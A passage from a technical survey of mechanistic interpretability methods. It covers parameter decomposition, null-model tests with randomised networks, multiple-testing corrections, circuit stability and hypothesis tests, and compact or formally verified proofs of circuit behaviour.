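- **Faithfulness:** the parts sum to the network's weights. Training penalises the squared difference.
- **Minimality:** the network needs few parts on each input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, keeps the k parts with the largest effects, and trains them to reproduce the network's output.
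- **Simplicity:** each part uses little machinery. The ideal measure is the total rank of its matrices. A rank-one matrix uvᵀ reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. Rank only takes whole values, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly, and APD penalises the matrices' singular values instead.

APD needs a lot of memory because every part takes as much as the whole network. The researcher also has to choose k, the expected number of active parts, and the results are very sensitive to that choice. Gradients describe small changes, so they can give a poor estimate of the effect of removing a part completely.

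### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition. Small trained networks predict the importance g_c(x) of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) then multiplies each piece by

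m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full, while a piece with importance 0 may stay in any amount. Training rewards the masked network for matching the original outputs and penalises high importance. A low importance is therefore safe only if the network tolerates random partial removal of that piece, together with random removal of others. Afterwards, the researcher has to group pieces that work together, possibly across layers.

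### Networks with known mechanisms

Both groups tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew.

| Network | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five features in two dimensions | One per feature | Found, but about 11% too small | Found, with sizes within 1% |
| The same, with an identity layer | Five, plus one two-dimensional part for the layer | Failed | Found |
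| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons in one layer | One per function in the input weights | Found, but some parts mixed two functions | Found |
| The same, with the neurons split over two layers | One per function, across both layers | Found, with more mixing | Found, but sensitive to the random seed |
| 102 functions computed by 51 neurons in three layers | One per function, across all three layers | Struggled beyond two layers | Found, but sensitive to the random seed |

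Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not produce the first result, because they can split a two-row matrix into at most two parts. The second result confirms the argument about the identity layer, since SPD used only two rank-one pieces for that layer.

APD split the output weights of the 50-neuron network into about 100 parts, one per function, whereas SPD treated them as a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known beforehand which division was right. They favour SPD's because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they attribute APD's to a poor choice of k. But when they raised SPD's penalty on importance, it also split the output weights into roughly one part per function, though with larger errors. So even in this tiny network, researchers have to use the reconstruction error to decide how finely to divide the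 weights.

### From toy networks to language models

Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination of removals, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds masks that an optimiser chooses to do as much harm as possible. The paper applies this method, *adversarial* parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The resulting decomposition uses about 10,000 rank-one pieces in total, and an average of 205 at each token position.

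| Pieces left in | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Important pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the important pieces reproduce much of its behaviour but miss a good deal of what it learned later.

The decomposition doesn't satisfy the strict rule about removal. The harmful masks moved the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is too much to ask. Suppose 10,000 inactive mechanisms each add noise of 0.01 with a random sign. Most of the noise normally cancels, leaving a total of about 1. An adversary who removes only the negative contributions leaves a total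 of about 50, although no single mechanism matters. To make this harder, they require the adversary to use the same masks for many texts at once when they evaluate a decomposition. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. In the second layer, one piece of the key weights responds to the word "it". A pair of pieces, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. Circuit studies that treat a head as the smallest unit would divide this mechanism among several nodes. According to a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum, a research website, adversarial removal mattered a great deal for identifying which pieces a prediction needs, and this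 casts some doubt on the subnetworks that other methods find.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in regular use (counted with a different threshold from the one above) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a whole layer, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. The stable count is encouraging, but two runs could use the same number of pieces and still divide the weights differently.

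In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) have since decomposed single matrices in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each rank-one piece is on exactly when one particular activation feature is on, and they train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. In one test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to pick which of five texts did not activate a piece, when the other four did. It was right 62% of the time for their pieces and 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance, for VPD's. VPD needs careful tuning for each model, so its score may mean that its training failed. The paper also reports pieces in GPT-2 small that match known roles in the indirect-object circuit, such as detecting repeated names and moving the right name to the output.

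However, Cao and colleagues left out VPD's losses on parameters and ablations, which had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Without these losses, training doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original weights, or the decomposition to remain valid when pieces are removed in any combination. The resulting pieces are easier to interpret, but there is less reason to consider them the network's mechanisms. The method may also be unstable in the way SAEs are, since its switches come from a sparse dictionary of activations.

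### The cost of a description

The minimum description length principle holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Braun and colleagues derive minimality and simplicity from it. If a decomposition has C parts, the cost in bits of describing what the network does on one input is

Σ (log₂ C + α · rank)

where the sum runs over the parts needed on that input. The first term is the cost of picking a part from the list. The second is the cost of describing the part, at α bits per unit of rank.

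Suppose there are 1,024 parts, so that picking one costs 10 bits. Two of them, A and B, have rank one. The network needs each on 100 inputs, and 80 of these inputs need both. If A and B stay separate, describing their use costs 200 × (10 + α) bits. If we merge them into one part of rank two, the network needs that part on 120 inputs, at a cost of 120 × (10 + 2α). (We can ignore the slight shortening of the list.)

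| α | A and B separate | A and B merged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 bits | 3,600 bits |
| 20 | 6,000 bits | 6,000 bits |
| 30 | 8,000 bits | 8,400 bits |

Both decompositions contain the same weights. Merging the parts saves bits when α is below 20 and adds bits when α is above 20. If α is zero, merging everything uses the fewest bits, which returns the original network. If α is very large, every part has rank one. Braun and colleagues describe α as setting the resolution of the decomposition, much like the scale that Greenspan and colleagues ask researchers to choose for features.

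### Do the criteria pick out one decomposition?

Parameter decomposition seems to have no uniqueness theorem like those for sparse dictionaries. Braun and colleagues assume that a unique set of mechanisms exists. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix can be split into rank-one pieces along any two perpendicular directions, but grouping the pieces gives the same part each time.

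The choices of α and of data are more serious ambiguities. Merging A and B saved bits only because the model tended to need both on the same inputs. With texts on which it rarely needed both, the same weights would give two mechanisms. Mechanisms defined in the weights therefore still depend on the data. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that weights alone do not determine which components the model uses.

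The answer also depends on using rank to measure simplicity. Suppose one mechanism reads direction v₁, another reads v₂, and both write to u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which still has rank one, even if the two mechanisms have nothing to do with each other. A penalty on importance gives no reason to separate them, because the combined piece is needed only when at least one of them is. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of uses n, roughly as n · log₂(1 + n). A piece with 1,000 uses costs about 9,970, while two pieces with 500 uses each cost about 8,970 together, so splitting pays. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by experiment and doubt that it is the best one.

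The same computation can also have a higher total rank when the architecture spreads it over several layers than when it sits in one. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the LLC could measure simplicity without this bias. But even a perfect measure of the weights' simplicity would leave out the nonlinear steps between them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and consider a general measure of computational simplicity an open problem.

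Redundant mechanisms are a problem under any of these measures. In the network from the first section, two nodes both copy the input. If we mark only the first node's weights as important, we can remove any amount of the second node's weights without changing the output, which satisfies the strict rule. Marking only the second node's weights satisfies it too. Marking both takes more bits, so the shortest description includes only one route, and the criteria don't determine which.

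## What must a test of a feature or a circuit show?

Parameter decomposition, sparse dictionaries and causal abstraction define their units in different ways, but a claim made with any of them needs the same information before anyone can test it. Take the claim that 26 attention heads form GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task. A testable version would state five things:

| What to state | Example |
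|---|---|
| The quantity to estimate | The share of the average logit difference that the circuit keeps |
| The inputs | Two-name sentences from a published list of templates |
| The interventions | Replace every head outside the circuit with its average over three-name sentences, and leave the MLP blocks running |
| The differences that don't matter | The order of the heads within a layer |
| The result that would refute the claim | A share below 80% on new sentences, or random circuits of the same size that do as well |

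In this form the claim is modest, and Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% partly supports it. The claim does not cover their three-step algorithm. A claim about the algorithm needs its own entries, including an error rate for sentences where both names occur twice, and that rate must be fixed before the test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* puts these choices into a formula. The researcher chooses a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the true one. The error of an explanation e is

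L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(true answer to q, answer to q given by e)

The best explanation has the lowest error. It is identifiable if any other explanation with an equally low error differs from it only in ways that don't matter. If even the lowest error is high, none of the allowed explanations is adequate. IIA equals 1 − L in the special case where the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

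If several explanations answer every question correctly, asking fewer questions can't narrow them down to one. Each still answers the remaining questions correctly, and other explanations may now do so too.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different). Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher level.

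Their example is a model that refuses some requests. If a probe can predict refusals from an activation h, the two are associated. But an earlier layer might cause both the refusal and the activation, in which case changing h would do nothing. To find out, a researcher compares the ordinary refusal rate with

p(refusal | do(h = h′))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to h′ instead of waiting for it to occur. Even a large average effect leaves a counterfactual question open. If the intervention turns 60% of harmful answers into refusals, we still don't know whether it would have stopped one particular answer.

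A researcher can run the same prompt through a network twice and change a single activation the second time, whereas a doctor comparing two treatments can't give both to the same patient under identical conditions. As Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the effect of the change is then exactly computable for a given input and replacement value. Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims very hard to verify, which seems too pessimistic for networks in this respect. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, a researcher must know which change of activation amounts to recognising harm, and what to hold fixed.

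| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This layer contains information about refusal | A probe that predicts refusals on new prompts |
| This activation affects refusals | An intervention on it, compared with similar interventions elsewhere |
| The model would have refused this prompt if the activation had been different | A rerun of that prompt with the stated change |
| This is the only refusal mechanism | Tests that rule out the alternatives |

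The last claim needs more than a higher rung, because finding one route to refusal never excludes a second.

In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a stronger claim than the method supports. Typically, researchers had patched activations and then wrote of "the" circuit, or of what a component "encodes". The figure falls to 47% if conventional uses of "the" and similar wording don't count. An AI model did the initial coding with human oversight. When the same model repeated the work from a fixed prompt, it found this mismatch in only 41.9% of cases. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures wording, and that loosely worded findings may still be correct.

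### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Interpretability researchers can check their own methods in a similar way with a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent.

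Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described what made each sampled feature fire, then used only that description to judge whether the feature fired on marked words in a text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

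A high score is good evidence that a feature's description is accurate, but not that training produced the feature. In a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, scores fell to about the level of guessing. But a network with fixed random weights still carries information about which word it received, so an SAE can find a feature in it that fires on "cat", and "fires on cat" is an accurate description of that feature.

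Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. This entropy is 0 bits if the feature fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract properties. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

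*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a formal test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. One experiment trained linear probes on activations from the language model BERT to detect whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

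These results don't mean that the other layers lack the information. Words such as "terrible" reveal a reviewer's opinion on their own, and random layers pass some of that on. The test measures what training adds, and different null models isolate different parts of it. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict places' latitude and longitude from the word embeddings alone with an R² of about 0.45. To test whether the later layers add anything, the null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Its R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, clearly below that of the trained model.

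In the 12-neuron experiments, comparisons with random groups of neurons from the same trained network showed that the chosen neurons were special, but couldn't rule out that another well-chosen group would also work. For alignment maps, the most worrying null result is still the perfect IIA that Sutter and colleagues obtained on untrained language models.

### Testing thousands of features

Suppose an SAE has 20,000 features, none of them related to deception. A researcher tests each one for a correlation with deceptive answers and accepts those with p below 0.05. Each feature has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the researcher will accept about 1,000 of them as deception features. Some will look convincing when presented with a few well-chosen examples.

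False positives can outnumber real findings even when some features are truly related to deception. If 500 features are related and the test detects them all, the other 19,500 will add about 975 false positives, which will make up about two-thirds of the accepted features.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0000025. This keeps the chance of even one false find below 5%, but with randomised networks as the null model, the researcher would need 399,999 of them to reach such a small p-value. Testing the accepted features again on new data often takes less computation. If the 500 real features all pass a second time, only about 49 of the 975 false ones will too, and the false share drops to 9%. Other procedures, such as Benjamini and Hochberg's, limit the expected share of false finds directly.

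None of these corrections would have removed the apparent success of probes on randomised BERT, because those probes beat guessing and not by luck. Only a comparison with a null model shows that BERT's training wasn't needed.

The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who tries 20 independent ways of analysing one meaningless feature. The chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

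### How much does a discovered circuit vary?

A circuit found on one set of prompts is an estimate, and another set may give a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters each. They used the indirect-object task, subject-verb agreement and a task called Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. They resampled each dataset 100 times and searched for a circuit each time, using gradients to estimate the effect of every connection.

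They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would each contain about 72% of the other's connections. The index was 0.790 with new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 with reworded prompts, though they did not reword the agreement task.

Part of the variation comes from the network. Even exact measurements in GPT-2 small, made without gradients, typically gave a connection's effect a standard deviation across inputs of about half its average. With the gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. When a cut-off is then applied to these noisy estimates, small differences determine whether a connection is included.

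Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the index for two circuits fell to 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on the indirect-object task. The indirect-object result is less worrying because the circuits were small, with six and nine connections, and shared one of 14 distinct connections. Circuits for this task also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so they were already poor explanations. The Greater-Than result is harder to dismiss because those circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three, yet both agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

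The choice of ablation also affected scores here, as Miller and colleagues had found for GPT-2 small. On Greater-Than, a circuit's disagreement with the model rose from 19% to 41% when Méloux and colleagues used averages for each token position instead of ordinary averages.

One tentative suggestion is to call a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. This is a useful minimum, but a method that returned the same wrong circuit every time would score 1. A low score can also overstate a circuit's instability, because the index gives a connection that barely matters the same weight as one the behaviour depends on.

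### Hypothesis tests and planted circuits

A stable circuit can still be incomplete or contain parts that do nothing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised a statistical test for each of three ideal properties:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's performance.
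- Minimality: every connection in the circuit matters.

The minimality test first estimates how much the score changes when a connection that doesn't matter is removed. It adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the path's connections and records the change. Repeating this at least a thousand times gives a range of changes. The test then compares this range with the change from removing each of the circuit's original connections, using a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections.

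| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits in compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Still, both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But the Greater-Than circuit could lose about half its connections, and the indirect-object circuit about 20%, with little effect on faithfulness.

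In the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. A circuit passes if the data don't reveal a problem, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues didn't study how often the tests miss real differences. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model does better on each prompt, not by how much, so a circuit that is far better than the model on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass.

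Their measurements also show that an ablation can mislead. They removed parts of the model by replacing activations with those from an altered prompt. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing the entire model this way did less damage than removing the circuit alone. The anomaly disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. But zeroing isn't always better, since it can put the network into states it never reaches in normal use. A conclusion is safer if it holds under both ablations.

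The compiled transformers serve as a small benchmark because their true circuits are known. Researchers can count the true connections a search misses and the false ones it adds. When these circuits pass all three tests, that is a good sign for the tests, but it doesn't show how often the tests would accept a wrong circuit. Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones. The description of each true circuit must specify the ablation, because Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit can depend on it. Training a network on a task with a known solution is a weaker substitute, because the network may solve the task in another way.

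Researchers have not agreed on one set of tests. *Dead Salmons* treats Shi and colleagues' work as the closest existing example of the testing it recommends, and extends the approach beyond circuits. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims and say the field's standards are still evolving.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

All the tests so far rely on samples, so they can miss a rare input on which the explanation fails. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

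They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 parameters. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. In the hardest case, where the other three numbers are all one below the largest, the largest gets about 53% of the attention.

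One can prove the model's accuracy without understanding it by running all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. Knowing how the head works allows a shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. Roughly speaking, if no single smaller number can outweigh the largest, no mixture of smaller numbers can either, so it is enough to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value.

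Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst-case value for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
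| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations based on the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points.

The trick in the last row uses a known relation between two parts. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but if we take the worst case of each part separately, we get 0 and −10, which add up to −10. If we first move the second part's average for each y into the first part, the worst cases add up to the correct total of 0.

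The bounds also reflect how well an explanation fits. One approximation assumes that the matrix governing attention has rank one and that only a number's size matters. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading causal explanations from any source, since they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But different explanations could lead to equally good proofs, so a tight bound doesn't show that an explanation is unique.

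Scaling is the main difficulty. If the vocabulary doubles, checking every input takes about 32 times as many operations, the second proof takes 8 times as many, and the shortest kind takes about 4 times as many. But short proofs are useful only if their bounds are informative, and worst-case errors compound. If four numbers are each up to 10% too high, their product can be 46% too high. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the possible error grew so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing, although the actual error was small. They suspect that larger networks often have no short explanation of why small errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases, which would be less certain.

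### Circuits with guarantees

A more recent method proves that a circuit matches its network, without requiring anyone to explain the circuit first. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software that engineers developed to verify neural networks. They gave it the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit C, and asked it to prove that

‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

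for every input z within a small distance of certain images. Their search removes one part at a time and keeps it out only if the proof still succeeds.

They tried this on small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and views from a taxiing aircraft. An ordinary search, which tested agreement only on samples, produced circuits that stayed within δ throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The new circuits were guaranteed by construction to stay within δ in every case, and were only slightly larger. But on the object classifier, the new search took about 50 minutes on average, while the ordinary one took a quarter of a second.

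The software can also prove that a circuit works for every value the removed parts could take over a range of inputs, so there is no need to choose between zero and average ablation. Circuits found with zero ablation met this standard in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with average ablation in 33% to 63%.

This stronger requirement also handles parts that cancel each other out, which Niels and Iván identified as a weakness of the usual criteria. If a circuit works whatever the outside parts do, adding one of those parts can't break it, provided the parts can take any combination of their individual values. Removing parts one at a time therefore ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed.

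A circuit that is exact on every input and has no unnecessary parts need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output should equal x₂. One component computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and the XOR of their outputs is also x₂. The single component and the pair are both exact on every input, neither contains an unnecessary part, and they have no component in common. A preference for the smallest circuit would select the single component, but that preference is an assumption about which explanation to choose and doesn't follow from the proof.

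Current verification software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. For language models, researchers still have to rely on sampled tests.
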